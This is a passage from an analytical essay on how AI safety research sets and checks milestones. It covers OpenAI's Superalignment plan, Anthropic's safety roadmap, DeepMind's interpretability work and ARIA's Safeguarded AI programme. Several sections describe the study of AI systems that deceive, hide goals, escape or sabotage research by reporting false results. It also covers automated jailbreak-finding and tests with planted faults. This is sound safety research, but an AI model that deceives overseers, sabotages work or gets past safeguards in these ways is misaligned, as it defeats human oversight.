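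This is still a good question milestone. It has a stated criterion for success, other people can try it, and ARC didn't need to guess when somebody would solve it. A long run of failures would also be informative, because if nobody can account for 432 weights, claims to understand a whole language model deserve suspicion.

### Wentworth's yearly plans

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has published his plan for alignment around the end of every year since 2021. The first version, *The Plan*, proposed to clear up basic confusions about what it means for something to be an agent, and then to build an AI system that learns human values. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working before AGI arrived, and expected researchers to have a general roadmap and set of tools within five years.

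In the 2022 update, he said he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, three for the core theory and five to make it work in practice. He thought the first year had gone as expected or slightly better, but he had replaced the second step. Researchers would now find a suitable goal among the concepts an AI system already had and redirect the system towards it, rather than build a system to learn human values.

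By the end of 2023, Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell had a result on "natural latents", mathematical conditions under which different minds should arrive at the same concept. They thought the theory was ready to try out, and spent three or four months on an image editor that would let users change such concepts inside an image-generating network. The 2024 update reported that it hadn't worked well and that they had learned very little from it. They had deliberately taken the quickest route at each step, which saves time only if a failure is informative, and this failure could have come from either the theory or the shortcuts. Like MIRI in 2020, they couldn't tell from their negative result what to change.

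The three years that Wentworth had allowed for the core theory ended in December 2024. A year later, he described natural latents as a first piece of the theory and the search for the next piece as wide open. Because he had written the numbers down, readers can tell that he was behind his own informal schedule, but not whether the plan is failing. He explained in 2023 that he looks for problems that would hold up many different plans, rather than trying to make one particular plan happen. This is a sensible way to work when the route is unknown, though it makes a missed date weaker evidence of failure.

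### Choosing people instead of projects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. It studied humanity's long-term prospects, including the dangers of advanced AI, before many academics took the subject seriously. In its final report (2024), Anders Sandberg attributes much of its success to finding talented people, tolerating eccentrics and protecting them from bureaucracy. The Institute gave little weight to plans, formal processes or hierarchy.

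The case for working this way is that nobody could have listed the deliverables of a field that didn't exist yet. A timetable drawn up in 2005 would probably have consisted of papers on questions that other philosophers already recognised. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which did much to bring the risks of AI to public attention, appeared nine years after the Institute opened.

Sandberg says that having so little structure sometimes backfired, and that an organisation needs more as it grows. He also recommends short, renewable contracts, because universities find it very hard to dismiss people. The Institute therefore had checkpoints for researchers rather than for projects. Researchers could drop an idea without breaking a promise, and the Institute could still part with someone who wasn't doing useful work.

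The report is the Institute's account of itself, and it can't show how many other free-spirited groups produced nothing. Freedom from the university's procedures also caused problems. Sandberg admits that the Institute hadn't put enough effort into its relationship with the philosophy faculty, which stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020. The Institute closed in April 2024.

### Years that outsiders can't check

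Funders of research without deliverables may pay for years of unsuccessful work. MIRI's donors were in this position between 2017 and 2020. They had no results to examine and no published test that the new research could fail, and the first public sign of trouble came about a year before MIRI abandoned the research. Researchers can also mislead themselves, since a growing sense of clarity feels like progress even if the ideas turn out not to work.

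Soares reasonably replied that researchers make faster progress when they don't have to justify half-formed intuitions to a wide audience. The reception of the two papers behind logical induction shows how such an audience can misjudge early steps. Having to give a demonstration might also have pushed MIRI towards whatever it could get working in time, as happened with Martin Marietta's vehicle. HHMI's biologists did well with long periods of freedom, but they had outstanding records and published results that other scientists could judge at the next review. MIRI could offer neither kind of evidence for its unpublished research.

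This is an argument against premature publication and badly chosen demonstrations, but it doesn't rule out private checkpoints. In 2018 Soares wrote that people at MIRI had models of "what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". They could have given a list of those feats to someone they trusted and discussed it each year, without publishing anything. MIRI had done something similar in 2016, when it presented logical induction to Dewey and Christiano before writing up the result. Open Philanthropy kept the result confidential at MIRI's request while the two of them reviewed it.

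## Dated safety goals at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published dates for safety work, whereas MIRI's donors had no date by which its unpublished research was supposed to produce a result. OpenAI named one goal four years away, and Anthropic published a list of smaller goals, most of them due within a year. Safety teams at these companies can test their ideas on some of the most capable AI systems, but they compete with product teams for staff and computing power.

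### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

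OpenAI aligned its chatbots partly by having people judge their answers, which stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. A team at the company therefore planned to build an *automated alignment researcher*, an AI system about as capable as a human researcher, and have many copies of it work on how to align systems whose answers people can't judge. To test whether it could trust this system, the team planned to use other AI systems to help people check the system's work, search for warning signs in its behaviour and internal activity, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the team's methods caught them.

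Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, objected to the order of these steps because he thought the human-level system could run amok before anyone could make it work on safety, the South China Morning Post reported. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, Filan raised a related objection. He argued that an AI system able to solve alignment has to be creative, good at planning and good at thinking about misalignment, so making it safe might be most of the problem. Leike replied that this was an empirical question. He said the system could be useful by doing many small tasks well, without long-term goals, and the team could compare its skill at deception and escape with its usefulness for research.

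OpenAI said that success would mean producing evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. This standard is demanding, but the conflicting reviews of MIRI's papers suggest that it might have taken a long time to tell whether OpenAI had met it.

### Working back from 2027

Filan asked where the team would need to be after two years to be on course. Leike answered by working backwards from the goal:

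| By | What the team should have | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | A solution to the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | – |
| Mid-2026 | An automated alignment researcher, mostly finished | Using it to find that solution |
| Mid-2025 | A good sense of which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy | Mostly engineering |

This left about two years for research and two for engineering, so the team had until mid-2025 to work out everything that nobody yet knew how to do. If it had a 30 per cent chance of finding the techniques by then, and a 90 per cent chance of finishing each of the two later steps on time, the plan would have had a 24 per cent chance of success. Making both later steps certain would have raised that only to 30 per cent, while doubling the chance of finding the techniques would have raised it to 49 per cent.

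Leike also said that nobody knew what a solution for superintelligence would look like. The plan still treated the final year as engineering because it left that research to the automated researcher. People could rely on the automated researcher's answers only if the techniques from mid-2025 had made it trustworthy, so the final year's outcome also depended on the mid-2025 milestone.

Leike chose mid-2025 by back-casting, which shows when a result is needed but not whether it is achievable by then. He described the milestone as having techniques that would make the team "feel confident" in the system, and the team itself would have judged whether it had met that standard. He named no earlier milestone, so half the project's time would have passed before the first scheduled check on the hardest part. As a more practical signal, he mentioned whether the team's methods helped to align GPT-5,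 OpenAI's next major model.

One experiment he proposed could have made the milestone easier to check. It involved training a model to pursue a harmless secret goal, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and then seeing whether the team's methods exposed it. The team could have written down how many such models it had to catch, including some that hid their goals in ways it hadn't practised detecting, and repeated the test every six months. A poor result after a year would have been a useful warning, but a good result would have been weaker evidence, because a model trained to deceive may differ from one that has learned to deceive by itself.

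If the automated researcher was late because AI in general was advancing slowly, the team would have more time. Filan asked about the worse case, in which capable models arrived on schedule but the safety techniques didn't. Leike said the team would have to tell the public it had missed its goal, and then look for more time or a better approach. So the team was accountable for the date, but missing it didn't commit OpenAI to delaying anything.

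OpenAI never tested the timetable. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, about 14 months before the first milestone. The company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

### The promised computing power

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said that it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set its computing budget every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more between reviews. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five of the sources said that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said that it had existed from the start.

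According to one source, nobody told the team how to count the 20 per cent. It might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. A daily.dev summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, gives the team's share as 1 to 2 per cent. If that second-hand figure is right, OpenAI was far behind under the first two interpretations but on schedule under the third, which would have made it impossible to show that the company was behind until the fourth year.

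Who would receive the computing power was also open to dispute. Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) asked whether the company planned to honour the pledge. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would continue to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years. Altman then posted that the pledge covered safety efforts across the entire company, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024).

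The original announcement partly supports him, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could include work on the chatbots OpenAI was already selling. A research plan depends on resources such as computing power as much as on its milestones, and OpenAI's plan had no agreed amount per year, no definition of which work counted toward the promise, and no outside party to measure it.

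OpenAI disbanded the team but did not necessarily abandon its research. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes reports that OpenAI moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would no longer work in isolation, though he thought critics had good reason for doubt. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that they wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn saw this as a shift from theories about future systems to tests of the models OpenAI was developing. It was also a shift from one distant goal towards frequent checkpoints, although OpenAI later set new long-range dates for automating research, starting with an AI "research intern".

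### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic set out its goals in a form that is easier to check. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks from its models, and added a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic (2026) explains there that many of its safety goals require different departments to work together, and that it hopes public dates will act as a "forcing function".

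When Anthropic completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the old wording to *Previous goals* (2026), with the target date and an account of what happened. It usually also gives a reason for a change. The National Academies found that ARPA-E's records lacked such reasons.

| Goal | Target date | Kind of milestone | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Output | Done by 2 April |
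| Write a report on policies for keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Output | Done on 29 March; no new goal followed |
| Publish policy proposals for the whole industry | 1 July 2026 | Output | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Moonshot: list what an extremely secure research environment would need, with early estimates of cost and time | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Output | "Broadly achieved" |
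| Moonshot: build a prototype that proves which model produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Output | "Broadly achieved", with a wider definition |
| Check that training and behaviour follow Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Output and result | Retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all paid outside testers together | 1 January 2027 | Result | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
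| Propose how governments can support independent evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Output | Open |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Result | Open |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems | 1 January 2027 | Output | Open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Output | Open |
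| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Output | Open, with two areas added |

Most of these are output milestones, and the first two were small. Anthropic had said it was highly confident of meeting both, so it learned little from doing so. They still led to decisions. The data report prompted a larger project, and Anthropic chose not to set a public date for it because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure. This was reasonable, since a public deadline adds little to work that already has the staff and attention it needs.

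### A stated test, passed early

Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. It also pays outsiders through a "bug bounty" if they find a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past these safeguards. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027, because this was a research problem. The internal findings would be assessed in a report on whether they were "more substantial in aggregate".

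By October, Anthropic had built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used eight questions for each of three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

This is a good example of a result milestone because Anthropic could have missed it and had said beforehand roughly how it would judge success. The comparison was also tough, since the system had to match the best human entry for each pair, not just the average one. But the February goal didn't include the 24 pairs or a definition of "substantial". It also covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the published comparison covers only biological ones. Outsiders will be able to judge the result better if Anthropic publishes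 the fuller account it has promised.

The milestone measured how well Anthropic can attack its own safeguards. If an automated system can outdo the best human attackers in two days, a well-funded adversary might build one too. Whether users are safer therefore depends on how quickly Anthropic can fix the weaknesses its system finds, and the October roadmap has no dated goal for that.

### Moving a moonshot

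One of the two moonshots dealt with a future in which the most capable governments try to steal Anthropic's models. The company wanted to know what its work would look like on isolated networks with strict physical security, and how much that would slow its researchers. The first phase was a form of de-risking, although its milestone was a document. It covered only an inventory and a preliminary estimate, after which Anthropic would decide whether to continue.

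Ten days before a 15 May deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It explained that the same people could do more good working on its long list of ordinary security improvements, and that early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. A rigid deadline would have forced the staff either to finish a less useful task or to report a failure. ARPA-E's directors often moved dates for similar reasons.

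In October the company said it had completed the inventory and built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity. It had not focused on physical security, which was part of the original idea. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so the project seems to have reduced its doubts. It published no figures for the cost or the delay.

The other moonshot was to attach a provable signature to a model's output, so that Anthropic would notice if an attacker had secretly altered or replaced the model. Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault. It then renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it now thinks several methods could provide enough assurance.

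The change may well reflect what the researchers learned from building the prototype. It also lowers the stated standard from proof to high assurance. The threat of skilled attackers was the reason for the project, but outsiders can't tell from the update how the prototype would fare against one.

### The retired alignment goal

The goal closest to alignment research fared worst. Anthropic has published a constitution that describes how it wants its model, Claude, to behave. By 1 October 2026, it planned to have several ways to check that Claude's training and behaviour agreed with the constitution. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" to think about which goals are most effective for alignment.

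Some of the work had gone as planned. The company kept the public constitution up to date, under a rule it had clarified in July, and included its alignment assessments in the reports it publishes with new models. It also deliberately trained misaligned models to test its arguments that Claude is safe, but less extensively than it had intended.

For one part of the goal, Anthropic had an additional process review a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing. There may have been no further conflicts to find, or the new check may have missed the same ones as the existing reviews, since it looked for conflicts that Claude could detect. Anthropic could distinguish the two by adding examples with known conflicts and seeing whether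 the check found them, but it doesn't say whether it has done this.

Stopping a process that finds nothing is a sensible use of a checkpoint. The decision to retire the whole goal is harder to judge. When Anthropic published the roadmap, it said it would try to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't carry them out. In the October update, Anthropic admits one shortfall but attributes the change to rethinking, so readers can't tell how much the shortfall contributed.

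The May version of Anthropic's roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) had seven open goals. By late October the company had declared three complete and retired one, leaving three open. Its new goals concern policy and security, so alignment, the area where researchers are least sure what to measure, is the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal.

### Public but not binding

The roadmap replaced a commitment that was stricter, at least on paper. Under earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause if its models reached a new level of dangerous capability before it had suitable safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which the company will openly grade itself. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead over its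 competitors and can't make a strong case that its most capable models are safe.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic can change the plan whenever it likes, so readers have to trust the company. He also thinks the goals miss the main danger. Anthropic says its systems might be able to automate the work of large research teams as early as 2027, and he argues that better records, security and red-teaming would not prepare it for AI that rapidly improves itself. If he is right, Anthropic could meet every date and still not be ready, much as Martin Marietta's vehicle passed its speed tests.

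Defenders of the change argue that the old gates distorted judgement. Under the old policy, the company could be forced to stop work if it found that a model had crossed a threshold, while its competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says this created enormous pressure to conclude that models were still below the threshold. The entrepreneur in Cornelli and Yosha's model has a similar reason to improve the signal instead of the project. Karnofsky also thinks some of the required safeguards could not be achieved in the time available, and that people work harder towards a goal that is ambitious but achievable.

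There is some evidence for his last point. Anthropic credits the earlier policy with getting several departments to build strong protections against jailbreaks, which was difficult but possible. The roadmap's jailbreak goal was similar. But a company that sets only achievable goals may leave out whatever would make its systems safe, and a full record of completed goals would then be misleading.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reacted badly to the new policy at first but liked it more on closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, since the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They think concrete near-term goals make Anthropic's progress easier to assess. Their main complaint is that Anthropic sets the goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to keep from the public. They suggest it could at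 least commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the roadmap. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a promise would also need an agreed method of counting the resources committed.

The current policy provides some outside checks, but they mostly concern things other than the dated goals. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, without judging the substance. The company must also discuss missed goals and changes to the roadmap in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Those reports need a full external review if the models are extremely capable and the company has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic briefs regularly on its risk assessments, can also request a review of all or part of a report, but that review may be private.

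Anthropic has graded its own work fairly candidly so far. It volunteered that it had neglected physical security and had tested its alignment arguments less than it intended. Even so, almost any company could describe its own project as "broadly achieved". Anthropic has recently promised to give independent evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information. They could check the grades by examining, for example, the jailbreak comparison or the evidence for retiring the alignment goal.

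### Detecting most problems by 2027

In April 2025, before the roadmap existed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more ambitious goal. He wanted *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Part of his case was an exercise in which one group at Anthropic hid a fault in a model and others tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

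Checking this target requires knowing how many problems a model has, and nobody knows that for a model in real use. Researchers can instead plant faults and test whether auditors find them. Suppose auditors receive 20 models with one hidden fault each and 20 without. If they find 15 of the faults and wrongly flag two of the sound models, they have detected 75 per cent of the problems with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Most people would accept that as "most", but the result applies only to the kinds of fault that researchers thought to plant.

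The retired alignment goal is the best public indication of where the work stands. Part of the goal was for interpretability to add meaningful evidence to what researchers could learn from a model's behaviour alone. Anthropic was only moderately confident about this part, and warned that applying the tools to a new model might take longer than preparing the model for release. Anthropic now says that interpretability is an important part of its alignment assessments and contributes evidence to all its recent reports on new models.

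That is progress, but the update includes no detection rate, so it doesn't show how many problems the tools would catch. Tests with deliberately misaligned models could supply that rate, but Anthropic did less of this testing than it had planned. The target isn't due yet, and Amodei didn't say whether he meant the beginning or the end of 2027. As things stand, it will be difficult to tell then whether Anthropic has met it.

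### Dropping a method that lost to a simpler one

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a clear answer about one of its main methods, the *sparse autoencoder*. Each of a language model's internal numbers tends to be involved in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry stands for something a person can name, such as a language or a tone of voice. Several groups had spent years improving the method, usually judging it by how accurately it reproduced the original numbers and how easily people could interpret the entries.

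In March 2025, the DeepMind team reported how well the method worked on a practical task, recognising harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training data. It compared classifiers built on the autoencoder's entries with ordinary probes, which, like the deception team's, use the model's numbers directly. The probes did better on the unfamiliar requests and needed less computation. Training autoencoders specially on conversations closed about half the gap. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one of its tools.

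Researchers could have kept improving accuracy and readability for years, with each improvement looking like a milestone. The practical task was a better checkpoint because there was a simple alternative that the method should have beaten if it was as useful as people hoped. The team also acted on the result, even though it specialised in this research.

This was still only one kind of task, and it was fairly favourable to probes because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder might be more useful to someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. Anthropic's researchers continued to develop related methods, and the exercise with hidden faults gave them some reason to. The DeepMind team said that sparse autoencoders weren't useless and that others needn't abandon them.

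Later in 2025, the team drew on this experience to advise researchers with a definite goal to choose a *proxy task*, a measurable problem they can work on now that stands in for the distant goal. Researchers who are exploring should instead set a time limit, stop when it expires to consider whether the work is still worth doing, and finish by testing what they have learned on a proxy task. The time limit works like the spike in software development.

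A proxy can mislead as badly as DARPA's speed targets did, so this advice depends on choosing a good one. A proxy is safer if researchers treat it as evidence about their method and replace it once they can improve their score without getting closer to the real goal. Tying their funding to the score makes the proxy riskier.

### A checklist without dates

"The Checklist", a 2024 essay by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, lists what a company like his would have to get right on the way to AI that is better than people at almost everything. It divides the whole problem into three phases by the capability of AI systems, without setting any dates. In the first phase, the systems can't yet transform society, and developers prepare. In the second, they can do much of the safety research themselves but aren't yet far beyond human ability. In the third, they are far beyond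 human ability, and decisions about them belong increasingly to governments and other public institutions.

Bowman's list is a decomposition, since people can work on its parts separately. One group can look for ways to make the first very capable systems reliable enough to help with research, while another works on preventing harm if the first group fails. Bowman called the list his best guess, and he could revise one item without rescheduling the others.

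Tying the work to capabilities instead of calendar dates also addresses a weakness in OpenAI's plan. If AI advances faster than expected, a safety measure finished on schedule in mid-2027 may still come too late. If the measure is instead due before a system can automate research, faster progress automatically brings the deadline forward. But the staff responsible don't know how long they have, and they may disagree about whether a system can already automate research. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure in cases where a finding about capability could trigger a pause.

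Besides its dated goals, Anthropic's roadmap has a section on what the company expects to have in place by the time its systems can automate the work of large research teams. That section still includes systematic alignment audits, although Anthropic no longer has a dated goal for them.

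## Government programmes for AI safety research

The British government funds AI safety research through two bodies that have published how they divide up the problem. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to back risky research, split its Safeguarded AI programme into parts for separate teams to build and fit together. ARIA has since cancelled much of that plan, so we can see which parts could continue without the others. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, starts from an argument that an AI system is safe and looks for research that would fill the gaps in the argument.

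### One guarantee, three technical areas

The Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple (2024), its first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. He argued that testing can't establish that a powerful model is safe, because a model that passes every test may still fail on a prompt nobody tried. He proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after a computer had checked a proof that it was safe enough.

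Suppose an AI system decides when the batteries on an electricity grid charge and discharge. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid that covers the ways demand and weather might vary. They also write a specification, such as keeping the chance of a blackout on any day below 1 in 10,000. Another AI system then searches for a proof that the battery controller meets the specification from every starting condition the model allows. A small, simple program checks the proof, so people have to trust the model of the grid but not the AI system that found the proof.

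Dalrymple divided this work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection:

| Technical area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling (TA1) | Nobody can define real-world safety formally | Software in which experts write models and specifications and check proofs |
| Machine learning (TA2) | AI that provably meets a specification couldn't compete economically | A controller with proven safety limits that outperforms ordinary ones in simulation |
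| Applications (TA3) | Nobody would use such a system | An organisation using one in practice |

The second objection matters only if the first has an answer, and the third only if the second does. Even so, Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would show a workable path to safe AI.

### The handovers and the £18 million grant

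The teams also needed each other's work by particular dates. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for machine-learning proposals issued in April, listed the main ones:

| Date | Handover or decision |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning team approves the requirements for the tooling software |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four |
| September 2026 | Theorists give the software developers a full definition of the modelling language |
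| August–September 2027 | The developers finish, and the machine-learning organisation takes over their code |
| End of 2027 | The application teams deliver products or pilot deployments |

The application teams would have had only about four months with the finished tools. DARPA's driverless vehicle had similarly suffered because it depended on work that arrived late. ARIA reduced this risk by funding application teams early to draft models by hand and find out what users needed. Dalrymple had moved the application teams' first funding call forward so that the other teams could learn from them.

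The theorists had more freedom to change their intermediate steps, but the software developers still needed the result by September 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 funded projects, which together are meant to produce one definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation. Dalrymple expected the theorists to reconsider their problems every quarter or even every month, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work.

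ARIA planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's money, to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. It reduced the risk by first offering up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and it reserved the right to fund none of the proposals. The winner would work through 2026 and 2027, send ARIA brief quarterly reports, and be measured against technical milestones that it had proposed and agreed with ARIA.

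ARIA encouraged applicants to list many research directions because they would want to drop most of them as they learned what worked. It also warned that the four technical objectives in this part of the programme depended on one another, and advised against tackling them separately or in sequence.

### A conversation before the gate

ARIA's June call for the full grant, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), set a deadline of 1 October 2025, with ARIA to review the proposals later that month. Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. General AI models had improved faster than he had expected, an impression that measurements from the research organisation METR supported. He now thought these models would soon supply many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop.

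ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, describes the decision to abandon the selection. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that they could stop so late. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

ARIA therefore made the decision before the scheduled gate. The gate might have produced the same result a few weeks later, but it was mainly designed to assess whether a team could do the research, run a suitable organisation, show the right motivation and benefit the UK. An excellent team could have met all these criteria and received £18 million for work that was no longer worth the money.

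In its call, ARIA asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and to predict how the results would change over two years because of their own work and because of general progress in AI. If a team expected to raise the share of safety claims it could prove from 20 to 70 per cent, but expected general models to reach 60 per cent without it, the grant would add only ten percentage points. ARIA could have made this a stopping rule by setting in advance the smallest gain that would justify continuing. Instead, the decision depended on Dalrymple mentioning his doubts and a colleague taking them further than he had.

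The deception team could use a rule such as "If by month 8 a general model spots deceptive answers as well as our probe does, we stop work on the probe." This would be easy to check, and it would guard against building a working probe that nobody needs, a risk the team's other milestones don't cover.

ARIA stopped before awarding the large grant, whereas ARPA-E terminated projects after they had started. Stopping early saved most of the money, although applicants had already put a good deal of work into writing proposals of 30 to 50 pages and finding at least £3.6 million from other funders.

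Whether ARIA was right depends partly on the grant's purpose. Nine of the call's fourteen main questions, and up to 40 of the 50 pages, concerned the organisation's governance, funding and security. ARIA had wanted a trustworthy body to control capabilities that could be dangerous if misused. General models can't replace such a body, although there is less reason to guard a capability that anyone can buy elsewhere.

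The technical evidence partly supports Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for cybersecurity projects, cites a test in which general models had to write programs and prove that the programs met given specifications. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, but on only 27 per cent in Lean. Proving that a controller keeps a power grid stable in bad weather may be much harder than these software tasks.

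### What happened to the other parts

ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, in which a few teams would have built products for settings such as power grids and supply chains. It let the first-phase projects finish. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now working with companies to test possible uses.

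ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme originally planned to keep powerful AI in a secure facility and release only narrower products with safety guarantees. This plan rested on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which rapid progress had proved false, according to the programme page. None of the scheduled handovers tested this hypothesis, so the teams could have met every deadline even after the applications had lost their purpose.

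The tooling teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives, and ARIA redirected the £18 million to expand their part of the programme. A proof checker doesn't depend on which AI system wrote the proof, so better general models make it more useful. Dalrymple had divided the tooling from the machine learning well, even though he had expected to need both.

The first plan made the machine learning part of the programme responsible for research on how affected people should decide which risks are acceptable. In August 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) moved this research to tooling, partly so that several academic groups could work on it instead of one organisation. The research is still in the programme, but it might have disappeared with the £18 million grant if ARIA had left it under machine learning.

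The tooling teams lost their intended customer, the machine-learning organisation that was supposed to approve their requirements and maintain their code from 2027. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis of May 2026, lists maintenance of the open-source tools among the questions ARIA is still trying to answer. Research that can be separated from the rest of a programme can still depend on it for someone to use the results.

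The tooling's survival only partly supports Dalrymple's claim that success in any one area would be valuable. It shows that the work could continue, but not that the tools are useful to anyone. In its list of projects, ARIA still describes the theorists' definition of the language as an intended output.

### New targets every eight weeks

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, wrote the new thesis as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. She kept the aim of using AI to produce mathematical proofs of safety but directed the first applications towards cybersecurity, where ARIA expects to have an effect sooner. A computer program is also easier to describe completely than a power grid, which depends on the weather and on what millions of people do. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be weaker evidence for Dalrymple's original claim about systems in the physical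 world.

In the £20 million cybersecurity call, ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build important software components and prove that they are secure. A separate "red team" would try to break them. The work runs in cycles of eight weeks:

- For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification.
- For one week, the red team attacks the component. It has been able to watch the work throughout, so it doesn't start from nothing.
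- In the last week, the blue team studies the attacks and agrees on its next target with ARIA.

ARIA changes its targets so often because it doesn't know how quickly AI will reduce the work that proofs require. According to the call, an earlier team needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. At that rate, three people would verify about 120 lines in six weeks. A sensible target therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the work AI can do, and an estimate made in September could be useless by the following spring.

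This is a better use of short cycles than counting finished tasks on a Scrum board, because an independent team tests the result and the plan is expected to change. Still, one week of unsuccessful attacks is only modest evidence of security, and a team that wants a clean record could propose an easy next target. ARIA has to approve each target, but this helps only if its staff can recognise an easy one.

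The call scheduled the first cycle for 1 September 2026, with an interim milestone after three cycles. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still said that the agency would announce the successful teams in the coming months. The agency was also inviting more blue teams to apply and reviewing proposals quarterly. There are no published results yet by which to judge the new plan.

### From a safety argument to a research question

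The AI Security Institute's alignment team published its research agenda in May 2025. It begins with *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, which engineers have long written for nuclear plants and railways. Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for an AI system whose work people cannot check, so the team sketches one and looks for the steps that lack support. It then tries to state each gap as a problem that specialists in other fields, such as theoretical computer science, could work on.

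*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues at the Institute, shows how this works. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the system through *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides which wins. The hope is that people can judge a dispute about a specific flaw even when they couldn't have found the flaw themselves.

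The argument that the system won't cause serious harm rests on four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest while the company is using it.
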